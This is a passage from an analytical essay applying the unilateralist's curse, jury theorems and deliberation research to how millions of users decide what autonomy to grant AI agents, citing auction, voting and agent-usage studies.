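Nobody knows exactly how many people could take a given step with an AI agent, but this isn't a serious obstacle if users know the average. *Extended Poisson Games and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Myerson 1994) analyses games in which the number of players follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of how many independent events occur, and players know only the expected number. Making the number of users random in this way doesn't change the result of the yes-or-no model. If a million users are expected, users following the best rule still launch a harmful initiative 42% of the time.

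Not knowing what number to expect is a more serious problem. For Meta's agent Muse, plausible figures include the 3 million people who gave it a task in a week and the 10 million who had set up accounts. In the bell-curve model, using one figure instead of the other changes the best threshold by less than a quarter of a unit. But in the yes-or-no model, if 10 million people act as though there were 3 million, they carry out a harmful initiative 84% of the time instead of 42%. Meta could publish a better figure, but it would cover only Muse, and users of other agents may be able to take the same action.

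The number of users may also depend on whether the initiative is harmful. *Information aggregation in Poisson elections* (Ekmekci and Lauermann, 2022) found that large elections reliably reach the right answer if and only if the expected number of voters is the same whichever answer is right. Permissions probably don't meet this condition, because a permission that lets an agent do more is likely to be both riskier and more popular. A large number of users is therefore a reason to suspect that the permission is harmful, and a user who only puts that number into the formula will be too optimistic.

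### One careless user in a thousand

A remedy that works only if everyone follows it needs to give each person a reason to follow it. In *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2012) considered people who have the same aims, are equally likely to see any given evidence and cannot communicate. He proved that if they all follow the best strategy they could share, none of them can improve the outcome by departing from it alone, so no one needs to enforce it.

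Armstrong also notes two weaknesses. First, the shared strategy may be worse than one that assigns people different roles. In the yes-or-no model, for example, a million people are wrong 31% of the time if they all follow the same rule and 25% of the time if they leave the decision to one person, but strangers have no way to choose that person.

The other weakness concerns strategies that involve chance. If everyone else follows the rule, one person can change their own odds of acting without making the expected outcome any worse, so they have no positive reason to randomise. A user who should act 2.2 times in a million could act every time they have a favourable impression, and on average this would do no harm. If all the users reason like this, they are naive actors again and the curse returns in full.

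Even this result assumes that people agree on the prior probability that an initiative is good. Fabrizi, Lippert and colleagues (2024) found in *Unanimity under Ambiguity* that when jurors have no definite prior probability of guilt, this can drastically undermine earlier results about the quality of unanimous juries' decisions. Users of a new kind of software are unlikely to have a definite prior either.

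In practice, some users will never have heard of the curse. Suppose that m of N users remain naive, while the rest use the threshold T. The chance that somebody carries out an initiative of value V* is

1 − F(−V*)^m × F(T − V*)^(N − m),

where F(x) is again the chance that an error is no larger than x. For a million users and the best threshold of 4.9, this gives the following figures.

| Users who stay naive | V* = −1 | V* = −2 | V* = −3 | V* = −4 |
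|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 (everyone) | practically 100% | practically 100% | practically 100% | practically 100% |
| 10,000 (1 in 100) | practically 100% | practically 100% | practically 100% | 27% |
| 1,000 (1 in 1,000) | practically 100% | practically 100% | 74% | 3% |
| 10 (1 in 100,000) | 82% | 21% | 1.3% | 0.03% |
| None | 0.2% | practically 0% | practically 0% | practically 0% |

If one user in a thousand stays naive, the million behave almost exactly like a group of a thousand naive people. For an initiative with V* = −3, the restraint of the other 999,000 lowers the risk only from near-certainty to 74%, and for milder harms it achieves practically nothing. Shading helps a great deal against the worst initiatives, because even a thousand naive people are unlikely to include one who is mistaken enough to act. At V* = −4, the risk falls from near-certainty to 3%.

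The careful users can't make up for the naive ones by shading more, because they can only refuse to act themselves, and each of them already refuses in almost every case. If they know that there are a thousand naive users, they may as well abstain altogether. Their choices matter only when all thousand naive users have declined, which rarely happens unless the initiative is worth about −3 or less. No good initiative would be lost if they abstained, since the naive users would carry it out anyway.

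Full compliance in a committee of five requires persuading only five people. Among a million users, even 99.9% compliance, which would be very hard to achieve, would leave a thousand people acting on their own opinions.

### Do people reason about being decisive?

Bostrom and colleagues conclude that it may typically be infeasible for each actor to correct for the curse alone, because people have limited powers of calculation and the value of a real initiative is seldom a single number that one can adjust up or down. The auction experiments that Thaler described support this conclusion, since bidders became more aggressive as their groups grew.

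Oil companies seem to do better. Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003), in *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions*, studied US government auctions of drilling rights off Texas and Louisiana between 1954 and 1970. Their data cover 1,260 tracts that received bids, and include what each tract eventually produced. They could therefore compare the average value of the tracts on which companies bid a certain amount with the average value of those they won at that price. The gap measures how much winning should lower a company's estimate of a tract's value. It averaged $2.7 million per tract where there were at most six serious potential bidders and $6.1 million where there were more, in 1982 dollars.

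Most of the twelve largest firms and consortia allowed for this. On the more competitive tracts, they typically bid about a third of what a tract would be worth if they won it. They didn't know which rivals were bidding on which tracts, although their scouts could see who was surveying the area. On tracts with fewer potential bidders, they tended to overestimate the value and bid too much. Texaco was the exception among the firms, as it ignored the fact that winning suggests an overestimate and bid more than its tracts were worth on average. A firm that does this in an auction loses its own money, but in a unilateralist situation it would have made the decision for the other eleven too.

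This is good evidence that people can correct for the curse without talking to each other, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The companies employed specialists, took part in auctions for years, and paid for their own mistakes. An agent's user has none of these advantages and may never find out when the agent harms a stranger.

Experiments with juries are closer to the yes-or-no model. Guarnaschelli and colleagues tested the theory in 2000 and found that people often voted against their own evidence when the verdict had to be unanimous, but not when a majority was enough. This is roughly what someone reasoning about decisiveness would do. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* cites the result as a sign that individuals can handle such situations, although it notes that the theory predicted the verdicts of whole groups less well. Li and Suzuki (2015), in *Jury Voting without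 Objective Probability*, found similar behaviour when they did not tell people how reliable their evidence was. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, which used larger juries, found that people voted this way, but generally less often than the theory predicts.

But people can have other reasons for voting against their evidence. Esponda and Vespa (2012), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*, point out that a juror may vote to convict just to avoid being the one who lets the defendant go. This juror votes as a careful reasoner would, without having reasoned carefully. Users might hold back from a risky initiative to avoid responsibility too, but anonymous users have less to fear from being responsible.

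Esponda and Vespa therefore designed an experiment that leaves little room for other explanations. A computer drew a ball from a jar of red and blue balls. The subject knew how many balls of each colour were in the jar, but did not see the one drawn. Two computerised voters saw it. If it was red, both voted red. If it was blue, each voted blue with a probability the subject knew, and otherwise voted red. The subject then cast the third vote, and won $2 if the majority named the right colour.

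The subject's vote matters only if the two computers disagree, which can happen only if the ball is blue. The subject should therefore always vote blue, even if nine of the ten balls in the jar are red. Working this out requires no arithmetic and no guesses about other people's intelligence. Yet after more than 40 rounds, 79% of the subjects who received no feedback were still getting it wrong, as were half of those who saw the result of every round.

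Hints hardly helped. When the experimenters asked how likely the ball was to be blue if the computers disagreed, 38 of the 76 subjects who were still voting wrongly gave the right answer, but only one of the 76 began to vote correctly. A written explanation of the correct strategy helped more. Among subjects without feedback, it raised the share who voted correctly from 28% to 57%. Many of the others copied the worked example but went wrong when the experimenters swapped the colours.

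In another version of the experiment, the subjects saw how the computers had voted before casting their own votes, and only 22% failed to draw the right conclusion. The experimenters then gave the original problem, in which subjects had to imagine the disagreement, to those who had succeeded, and 79% of them got it wrong. Most subjects could learn from others' votes only when they saw them. In a separate experiment on how people update their beliefs, Aina, Amelio and Bruett also found that people treat information as less informative when it is hypothetical. Users who try shading face the harder version of the problem, because when they decide what an agent may do, they do not see how many others have considered the same step and declined.

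## Can users defer to peers they cannot see?

Deference in belief means moving one's own opinion towards other people's. A user who knew what the others thought could learn from it directly, without the reasoning about decisive choices that most of Esponda and Vespa's subjects failed at. Users of AI agents rarely know what the others think, but they can try to estimate what the others would think. A remedy based on such estimates would not require users to know one another's names or be in contact.

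### Why rational people can't agree to disagree

In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that, under certain conditions, rational people cannot knowingly disagree. *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (Kelly, 2006) lists three. The people revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. They start from the same prior probabilities. Their opinions are also common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows this, and so on.

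The theorem works because an opinion carries information about the evidence behind it. Suppose Ann and Ben are considering the same initiative in the bell-curve model, where true values vary as much as errors do. Ann's estimate is +2 and Ben's is −1. Part of any estimate is probably error, so by Bayes' rule they halve their estimates, to +1 and −0.5. If they share only these halved figures, each can double the other's to recover the original estimate. Bayes' rule then gives both of them an expected value of (2 − 1)/3, or about +0.33, so they agree without having shown each other any data. If a million users with independent errors could do the same, they would all reach the same very accurate estimate, and no user would be more optimistic than the rest.

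Strangers are unlikely to meet these conditions. Kelly points out that sharing a prior amounts to agreeing in advance on what any piece of evidence would show, and a security engineer and someone who installed a shopping agent last week probably don't agree on that. Their opinions aren't common knowledge either, since most users never state an opinion about a permission. Bostrom and colleagues add that the stated opinions would have to be honest. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) identifies four more assumptions that Aumann's proof uses but his theorem doesn't state. One is that people have common knowledge of which prior they share. Two strangers with the same prior may therefore still disagree, because neither knows that the other shares it.

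Other people's opinions can still be useful evidence when the theorem doesn't apply. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, quoted by Econlib (2015), call an opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". How much weight an opinion deserves depends on who holds it.

### Strangers as peers

Philosophers have mostly studied disagreement between epistemic peers, whom Kelly defines as people who are equally familiar with the evidence and arguments on a question, and equally intelligent, thoughtful and free from bias. According to the equal-weight view, a peer's opinion should count as much as one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) illustrates this with David Christensen's example of two friends splitting a restaurant bill. One calculates that each person owes $43, the other $45. They are equally good at mental arithmetic, so each should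 become about as confident in the other's answer as in their own.

Kelly disagrees. He argues that if two peers have studied the same evidence, the opinion of one adds nothing to that evidence. Either may reasonably conclude that the other has misjudged it this time, just as one of two equally skilled chess players can win a particular game. His opponents reply that this begs the question, because the only sign of the other person's mistake is the disagreement itself.

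Users of AI agents can mostly avoid this dispute because they have had different experiences. Kelly accepts that another person's belief deserves considerable weight when it rests on evidence we lack. So whichever view of peers is right, a user whose agent has never caused trouble should listen to one whose agent has deleted a stranger's files.

But users usually can't tell how competent a stranger is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls disagreements with people of unknown competence "unknown cases", and gives the example of a neighbour who disagrees about next year's property taxes and may or may not follow local politics. It suggests treating such people like peers. Two people almost never weigh exactly the same, but someone who can't tell which is heavier has to decide as if they did, and the same goes for competence. *Foley's Self-Trust and Religious Disagreement* (2013) likewise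 argues that Richard Foley's reasons for dismissing a stranger's disagreement are insufficient, though it deals with religion rather than risk.

Not knowing who somebody is therefore doesn't make their opinion worthless. The greater difficulty is that most users' opinions are unknown too.

### People who would have disagreed

Kelly argues that disagreement nobody has expressed can matter as much as actual disagreement. In Kelly's example, a tyrant has killed everyone who would have disputed some claim. The survivors all agree, but their agreement is no reason for confidence, since the killings have nothing to do with whether the claim is true. Not all possible disagreement matters, because an insane person could dispute anything. Kelly argues that its importance depends on how good the dissenters' reasons would be. If so, a user should examine the reasons and needn't count the dissenters.

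For a user, this means looking for the best arguments against a permission, which anyone can do alone. This is sensible, but it doesn't lift the curse, because a million people who all examine the arguments carefully will still make some errors. Kelly considers only what one person may reasonably believe.

Barnett and Li, in *Conciliationism and Merely Possible Disagreement*, give opinions a larger role by treating people as biased coins. In their example, a warehouse holds a million coins, each more likely to land on the true answer to some question than on the false one. Flipping more coins gives better evidence. If a tyrant destroys every coin that is about to land on "no", the missing coins still count as evidence, because anyone who knows what he did knows how they would have landed. But the mere possibility that another coin could land on "no" provides no evidence.

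Their test is whether the way an opinion was selected makes it more or less likely to be a "no". Actual opinions can fail this test if they were selected because they disagree. Suppose a million equally able students take an exam, each with a 90% chance of answering a given question correctly, and the teacher shows one of them a list of 100 who gave a different answer. The list shouldn't worry the student, because about 100,000 others would get the question wrong even if the student's answer were correct. A single different answer from the student at the next desk is more worrying, because nobody picked that student for disagreeing.

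The opinions users see from each other are probably a skewed sample too. Someone who gives an agent free rein and likes the result has a story to post, but someone who considers granting the same permission and declines has nothing to show, so other users don't see that decision. A user who reads enthusiastic posts should allow for all the people who quietly decided against it.

Consulting even a small sample of peers would help a good deal if the sample were fair. Suppose each of a million users asks four strangers chosen at random about an initiative, and goes ahead only if at least two of them also favour it. If everyone's errors are independent, the chance that somebody goes ahead with an initiative whose value is −3 falls from near-certainty to at most 1.5%, though at a value of −2 someone will almost certainly still go ahead. This remedy doesn't require names or a list of users, but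 it does require access to people whose opinions haven't been filtered. Four friends who got their opinions from the same article provide fewer than four independent opinions.

### Imagining the vote

Under the imagined-vote norm, users go ahead only if they judge that a majority would approve. If everyone guessed correctly, this would have the same effect as a real vote, and a million users with independent errors would almost never carry out a harmful initiative.

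An isolated user, however, has little to base the guess on. Suppose good and bad initiatives are equally common and a user estimates an initiative's value as slightly above zero. The initiative is then more likely to be good than bad, and most people have favourable estimates of a good initiative, so the user should guess that a majority would approve. Likewise, a user whose estimate is below zero should guess that a majority would object. Everyone then does what a naive actor would do, so the norm achieves nothing, even though nobody has reasoned badly. Users who know that most such initiatives are harmful will be more cautious, but unlike with shading, their caution won't grow with the number of users.

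The norm can work only if users know something about other people's opinions besides their own. Even then, people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, which psychologists call the false-consensus effect. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a user's guess at the typical estimate is a mixture of the truth and the user's own estimate, with a weight w on the latter:

guess = (1 − w) × V* + w × (V* + error) = V* + w × error.

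The user goes ahead if the guess is above zero. For a harmful initiative, this requires an error larger than −V*/w, so halving w has the same effect as making the initiative look twice as bad to naive actors. The table shows the chance that somebody goes ahead.

| Weight on own opinion | 5 users, V* = −1 | 1,000,000 users, V* = −1 | 1,000,000 users, V* = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (naive) | 58% | practically 100% | practically 100% |
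| 1/2 | 11% | practically 100% | 0.1% |
| 1/4 | 0.02% | practically 100% | practically 0% |
| 1/5 | practically 0% | 25% | practically 0% |

Bostrom and colleagues anticipate this problem and reply that poor guesses should still reduce the curse somewhat, provided that the people most in favour realise they are at the optimistic end. The table supports them for five users, and for a million users when the initiative is very harmful. For milder harms, a million users also have to know roughly how optimistic they are. For example, when V* is −1 and w is one half, a user whose error is 3.5 has an estimate of +2.5 and guesses that the typical estimate is +0.75. This user knows they are unusually enthusiastic but still believes that most users agree with them. Among a million users, more than 200 have an error at least that large.

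The model also assumes that people's errors about what the majority thinks are independent. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people privately hold one opinion but wrongly believe that most others hold the opposite one. If most users were uneasy about a permission but thought everyone else was comfortable with it, the imagined vote would mislead the typical user as well as the optimist.

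Other users may be fairly predictable. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that people's decisions about what data an agent may use depend heavily on context, but are consistent across groups of users within a given context. Its prediction model was right 66.9% of the time for people with no recorded earlier choices, and 94.4% of the time when it was highly confident. A majority should be easier to predict than an individual, so software might guess the result of an imagined vote better than a user could. But these decisions were about access to people's own data, and people's willingness to take a risk themselves is poor evidence of what they would approve for everybody.

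The result of an imagined vote would also depend on the question. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) asked people whether an assistant should take certain actions automatically, only after asking, or never. One item was a necessary fee of under $40 for a task the user had requested, and another was an optional extra that the assistant thought would make a trip smoother. Both are small purchases, so someone imagining a vote on "small purchases" has to decide which kind the voters have in mind.

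### What the supplier can see

The companies that supply agents can observe what their users allow. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions, including sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

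Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they were still supervising it but no longer checking every step in advance. That is plausible for programming, where users can test the result. But Anthropic notes that experienced users may also have been attempting harder tasks, which need more human input.

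When other companies build agents on Anthropic's models, Anthropic sees individual actions but can't reliably connect them into sessions or tell whether a person reviews the result later. It can't see agents that run on competitors' models. It can count people within Claude Code, where another of its studies covered about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people. Outsiders need permission to study this data. Anthropic let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, analyse roughly 250,000 conversations through a tool that protects privacy, and released the aggregate data. Figures like these could replace a user's guess about the majority without revealing who the other users are.

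### When the majority is permissive

Published figures on other users' behaviour would help only if the majority were a good guide. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests, and that 62% had at some point switched off the requests or told the agent not to ask again before running commands. Yet only 25% of sessions began with the requests switched off. A user could cite the first two figures as evidence that most people favour more autonomy, or the third as evidence that they don't. All three figures describe behaviour before August 2026, when Anthropic began replacing most of the requests with an automatic check.

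Approving a request is also weak evidence of an opinion. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. If each member of a group of five is right 13.6% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, so deferring to it would be worse than trusting one person at random. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less than usual, and Anthropic was arguing for its automatic check. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, which suggests that they do exercise judgment when a request merits it.

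Deferring to a permissive majority leads users to grant more autonomy. Suppose 62% of 10 million users favour a permission. If everyone follows their own opinion, 6.2 million grant it. Bostrom and colleagues word the imagined-vote norm as "if and only if", so if everyone guesses the majority correctly, the other 3.8 million should grant it too. If the damage is proportional to the number of users who grant the permission, it rises by about 61%. Cautious users could adopt only the restrictive half of the norm and continue to refuse, but the norm would then restrain nobody, because the 6.2 million would still grant the permission.

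The majority may be right. Anthropic argues that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and it classified only 0.8% of the actions taken through its public interface as irreversible. Experienced users also know more about the agent than beginners do, which is a reason to defer to them. But users with 750 sessions don't include anyone who gave up after a bad accident before reaching that number.

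The same kind of selection affects who gets a vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people can't undertake an initiative only because they thought it was a bad idea and so never acquired the means. Someone who thinks agents are too dangerous to install is therefore left out of an imagined vote among agent users, even though that person may also be harmed.

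## Can millions of users deliberate or vote?

Users who cannot guess what the majority thinks could discuss the question or vote on it. The process would have to pool what people know, turn it into a decision, and get people who took no part to obey. Large numbers make the pooling easier, and a random sample can decide on behalf of millions. Getting enough strangers to obey is much harder, because one user who ignores the result may be enough to cause the harm.

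### Why a vote gains from large numbers

Under Condorcet's jury theorem (1785), a majority vote on a question with one right answer becomes almost certain to be correct as the group grows, provided that voters are right more often than not and their errors are independent. If each voter is right 51% of the time, a majority vote among 101 people is right about 58% of the time, among 10,001 people about 98% of the time, and among a million people almost always.

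If an initiative is only just harmful, with a value of −0.01 in the bell-curve model, about 49.6% of people will mistakenly favour it, so some 496,000 of a million naive actors would go ahead. If the same people voted, the initiative would almost certainly lose, because about 8,000 more people would vote against it than for it, and chance rarely shifts that margin by more than 2,000.

Not everyone has to vote. *Aggregating Information by Voting* (McMurray, 2013) models an electorate whose members share an aim but differ in expertise. The less informed do best to abstain, because their votes are most likely to change the result when those votes are wrong. In the paper's simple examples, 50 to 60% of people vote, which is the best possible turnout, and a large electorate still almost surely picks the better policy. Low turnout among agent users would therefore not be a problem in itself, provided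 that people abstained because they knew little about the issue, not because they were busy or hadn't heard of the vote.

### When everyone relies on the same evidence

The theorem's weak point is its assumption that voters err independently. *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2002) gives the example of an innocent person's hair that the wind blows to the scene of a crime. All the jurors see the same hair, and adding jurors doesn't make it less misleading. In the paper's model, jurors interpret the shared evidence independently, and each is more likely than not to interpret it as an ideal observer would. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to agree with the ideal observer, so the majority's chance of being right approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading.

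Suppose everyone judges a permission by the same published safety test, which gives the right answer 90% of the time, and each person interprets the test correctly 75% of the time. One person is right 70% of the time (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25). A majority of a million is right 90% of the time, and no larger electorate can do better. Discussion may not help, since the shared evidence can include a jury's own deliberations, as Dietrich and List point out, and a persuasive speaker who is wrong can mislead everyone at once.

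Users who ask an AI model whether a permission is safe may share evidence in this way, since millions of them consult the same few models. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that leading models reflect a relatively narrow set of human values. It also cites a study in which AI agents with opposing political positions drifted towards the underlying model's leanings as they debated. This research is about values and politics, so it doesn't show how far models make the same mistakes about risk.

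Shared errors make the curse milder but the vote less reliable. The table shows both effects for a million people and an initiative with a value of −1. Each person's error is the sum of a shared part and an individual part. The first column shows how much of the error's variance comes from the shared part.

| Shared part of the variance | Chance that at least one naive actor goes ahead | Chance that a majority approves |
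|---|---|---|
| None | practically 100% | practically 0% |
| 50% | practically 100% | 8% |
| 90% | 71% | 15% |
| 99% | 30% | 16% |
| All | 16% | 16% |

Voting is safer than acting alone unless people share all their errors. But as people share more of their errors, voting loses much of its accuracy well before the curse becomes mild. A group of voters with varied sources of information is therefore more useful than one that is merely large.

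### Letting a sample decide

The political scientist James Fishkin describes a "trilemma" in which mass participation, political equality and careful deliberation are hard to achieve together. Using a random sample sacrifices mass participation to achieve equality and deliberation. About 500 people are enough to estimate the public's opinion to within four or five percentage points, whether the public numbers a hundred thousand or ten million. If each of 501 people has an independent 55% chance of being right, their majority is right about 99% of the time.

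Sampling also prevents anonymous users from voting many times, as they could in an open online vote. The social network Moltbook, for example, registered about 88 agents for every human owner. The organisers of a panel choose the participants, so they can check that each is a different person without publishing anyone's name.

Fishkin developed deliberative polling at Stanford in the 1980s. Organisers question a representative sample, give its members balanced information and time to discuss it, then question them again. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), the process often changes average opinions substantially and measurably improves participants' knowledge.

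In November 2025, Fishkin's laboratory used this method to ask 503 people in the United States and India about AI agents. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part in the project. Academics and civil-society groups checked the briefing materials for balance. Participants questioned experts and held small-group discussions on an AI-assisted online platform. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to these uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completed an action.

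The forum shows that a few hundred strangers can deliberate about the autonomy granted to AI agents and reach usable conclusions. But the safeguard they suggested may be weaker than they expected, because only 13.6% of testers in Anthropic's coding study refused a clearly dangerous command. Participants also mostly considered what would make an agent trustworthy to its own user, whereas the curse concerns harm to others.

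Deliberation does not always make people more cautious. Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes an earlier forum with Meta, after which fewer participants agreed that more proactive agents are intrusive. This is not a defect if the participants had learned something, because a panel is supposed to correct excessive caution as well as excessive optimism. But it means that anyone who wants to guarantee restraint needs a different remedy.

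### Can AI make the discussion larger?

In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published a study of the Habermas Machine, an AI system that helps people with different opinions find common ground. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* Each participant writes a short opinion, and a language model drafts several possible group statements. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. Participants then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it by the same process. In the study, participants endorsed the system's statements more than those of human mediators, and their groups were less divided afterwards.

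The groups had at most five members. To involve more people, Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then repeating the process among groups of tables. With ten million users, this would take seven levels. Nobody has shown that it would work at that scale, and Tessler and colleagues warn that large groups might produce bland statements. For example, ten million people might accept that "agents should act responsibly" and still not know whether to let an agent send emails. It would also be hard to check whether a statement based on 1,000 opinions included invented ones.

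Anthis and colleagues went further and had AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. Each agent interviewed the person it would represent, then joined a discussion with other agents. When the agents drafted policies in ordinary language for simulated people, they agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest opportunity. The researchers therefore had them divide a fixed budget among four priorities, so that more money for one meant less for another.

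In the experiment with real people, 746 participants tried three ways of setting such a budget. Their average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for joining the discussion themselves, 6.9 for sending an agent, and 6.1 for giving their opinions to a single AI system that decided alone. Sending an agent was thus a tolerable substitute, and a person can send one to far more discussions than they could attend.

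But giving people equal representation did not give them equal influence. In almost 6,000 discussions on behalf of simulated people, agents moved the budget further towards their person's preferences if that person told them to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Influence also depended on the underlying model. Of the five tested, Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large the least. A user who discovered this could gain influence by changing the instructions or switching models. Anthis and colleagues also think that putting millions of agents into one discussion would be impractical, and suggest committees that pass their proposals to other committees.

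Simulating the public without interviewing anyone would be cheaper still, but so far it doesn't work well. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) recreated a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. For each model tested, the researchers built 498 agents from the participants' survey answers and had them debate in groups of six. The agents reproduced neither the participants' initial opinions nor the way those opinions changed. If a supplier polled simulated users, the results might therefore reflect its model more than its users' views.

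### Bargaining instead of voting

Voting is unreliable when a permission benefits users at other people's expense, because the users may vote for it. Bargaining might work better, since it doesn't require people to share an aim. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were easy, a polluter and a neighbour could make a private deal without regulation. In practice it is seldom easy, because people have to find each other, negotiate and enforce the agreement. Krier (2025), in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, argues that AI agents could remove most of these obstacles. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

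In one of his examples, a family whose child has asthma has an agent that charges delivery trucks for driving down their street. Each truck's agent works out whether to pay or take another route. If a factory wants to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents can form a coalition at once and name a collective price.

The same could apply to a user who saves $10 worth of time a week by letting an agent send emails that cost their recipients $30. If the recipients have a right to be left alone, the user would have to pay them at least $30 for something worth $10, so the user won't buy the permission. If the user has a right to send the emails, the recipients could offer $20 a week to stop them, which would leave both sides better off. Either way, a selfish user gives up the harmful permission, which shading and deference could not achieve.

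Krier acknowledges that somebody must first decide who has the right, and that this choice affects who ends up richer. The choice matters even more in a unilateralist situation. If anyone may publish a dangerous secret, the people at risk would have to pay everyone who knows it, and a single refusal would make all the other payments useless. If publication instead requires the consent of everyone at risk, one person can block it even when it would do good, which is the spoiling version of the curse. To deal with such holdouts, Krier proposes a bargaining club. Each member privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and the software makes a single offer on behalf of them all. People would have to agree to join, however, and to accept the club's decision.

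Negotiating through AI agents may also be harder than Krier hopes. Imas and Krishnan gave AI agents a simple barter problem in which each had one good and wanted another. With 8 to 12 agents, fewer than half of the trades succeeded, but all of them did when Imas and Krishnan added a central exchange with money. Better models may need less help, and trading goods differs from bargaining over harm. But Imas and Krishnan conclude that agents will need institutions designed from above, including systems for identity and reputation, which anonymous users may not have.

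The result may depend on whether the agents share a platform. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter by economists, predicts that agents will make transactions much cheaper, with effects that depend partly on whether they work within one platform or across several. Meta could give all Muse agents a common way to bargain, but it couldn't require OpenClaw owners to use it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) notes that no central authority governs agents on the open internet, so controls there depend on shared infrastructure and collective action.

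Krier's proposal still needs the state. Courts would have to enforce the agreements, and the police would have to deal with people who want to cause harm, because someone planning to release a pathogen would not bargain. He also excludes catastrophic risks, which he thinks the state should forbid and nobody should be able to buy the right to impose. Bargaining therefore works best for the many small harms that agents cause in ordinary use, where people can put a price on the damage and the user is identifiable enough to pay.

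### Getting everyone else to obey

One willing person can carry out a decision to go ahead, but a decision to hold back works only if everyone complies. The majority-vote norm of Bostrom and colleagues therefore prevents the unilateralist's curse only if those outvoted comply, even though they think the initiative is a good idea.

Suppose a million users vote on an initiative with a value of −3. About 1,350 of them will mistakenly favour it, and the rest will vote it down. But if each of those 1,350 has even a one-in-a-thousand chance of ignoring the result, the chance that somebody goes ahead is 74%, the same as when one user in a thousand fails to shade. Partial compliance with a vote helps more when harm grows with the number of people who act.

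A sample's decision binds everyone else even less. Users who were not invited to the Stanford forum never promised to follow its results, and may not know that it took place. Tessler and colleagues say that systems like the Habermas Machine are not meant to produce binding policies, and that a policy may affect far more people than took part in the discussion. The forum doesn't bind the companies involved either. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) calls the exercise "public consultation" and contains no commitment to follow the results.

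Still, a well-meaning user has a reason to obey the panel even without having promised to, because its decision is evidence. Suppose a permission is equally likely to be good or bad, and a user has a favourable impression of it. Such impressions are right 75% of the time. A panel of 501 people, each with an independent 55% chance of being right, decides against it. The chance that the permission is good is now less than 4%, so the user should refuse it. Unlike an imagined vote, a published result gives the user information about other people's opinions, and the user doesn't have to do the hypothetical reasoning that most people find difficult.

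The evidence is weaker if the panel might have been misled. If its decisions are right only 90% of the time, the chance that the permission is good is 25%. A user might still reasonably grant it if the possible benefit were more than three times the possible harm. The decision gives no reason for restraint to users who care only about their own convenience or who want to do harm. Panels can replace some of the coordination that a vote requires, but only among people who broadly share an aim and hear about the result.

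### Who should vote?

Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should vote. The majority-vote norm limits the vote to people able to undertake the initiative, which is much harder to do with AI agents than with five nations. No list covers the users of every service and the owners of software that runs on private computers, but survey companies routinely sample the general public. So the Stanford forum used nationally representative samples rather than lists of agent users.

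There are also moral reasons to include everyone affected. A wider electorate would offset the permissive bias of a users-only vote, because it would include strangers who may bear some of the harm and people who refuse to use agents. These voters may know less about the software, although a panel can hear from experts. Bostrom and colleagues mention the alternative of admitting only people competent to judge the initiative, but somebody would have to set the test of competence.

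A wider electorate isn't always more restrictive. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American involvement in Vietnam. Most people with access to the papers presumably opposed a leak, but a vote that included outsiders might have approved it. Similarly, people who would benefit from agents' actions might want agents to have more autonomy than their cautious owners would grant.

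The remaining proposal is to exclude from the vote anyone who won't accept its result. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations deciding whether to go ahead with a geoengineering project. Four agree to obey a vote, while the fifth wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. It seems unfair to let the fifth nation influence the others without making the same sacrifice, and excluding it may encourage it to cooperate.

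That incentive almost disappears in a large group, because one vote in ten million, unlike one in five, hardly ever changes the result, so a user loses practically nothing by being excluded. The organisers would also have to know who intends to disobey. A nation that breaks its word on geoengineering is likely to be found out, whereas an anonymous user can promise to obey, cast a vote and then ignore the result without anyone noticing.

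## Does a norm of restraint hold among strangers?

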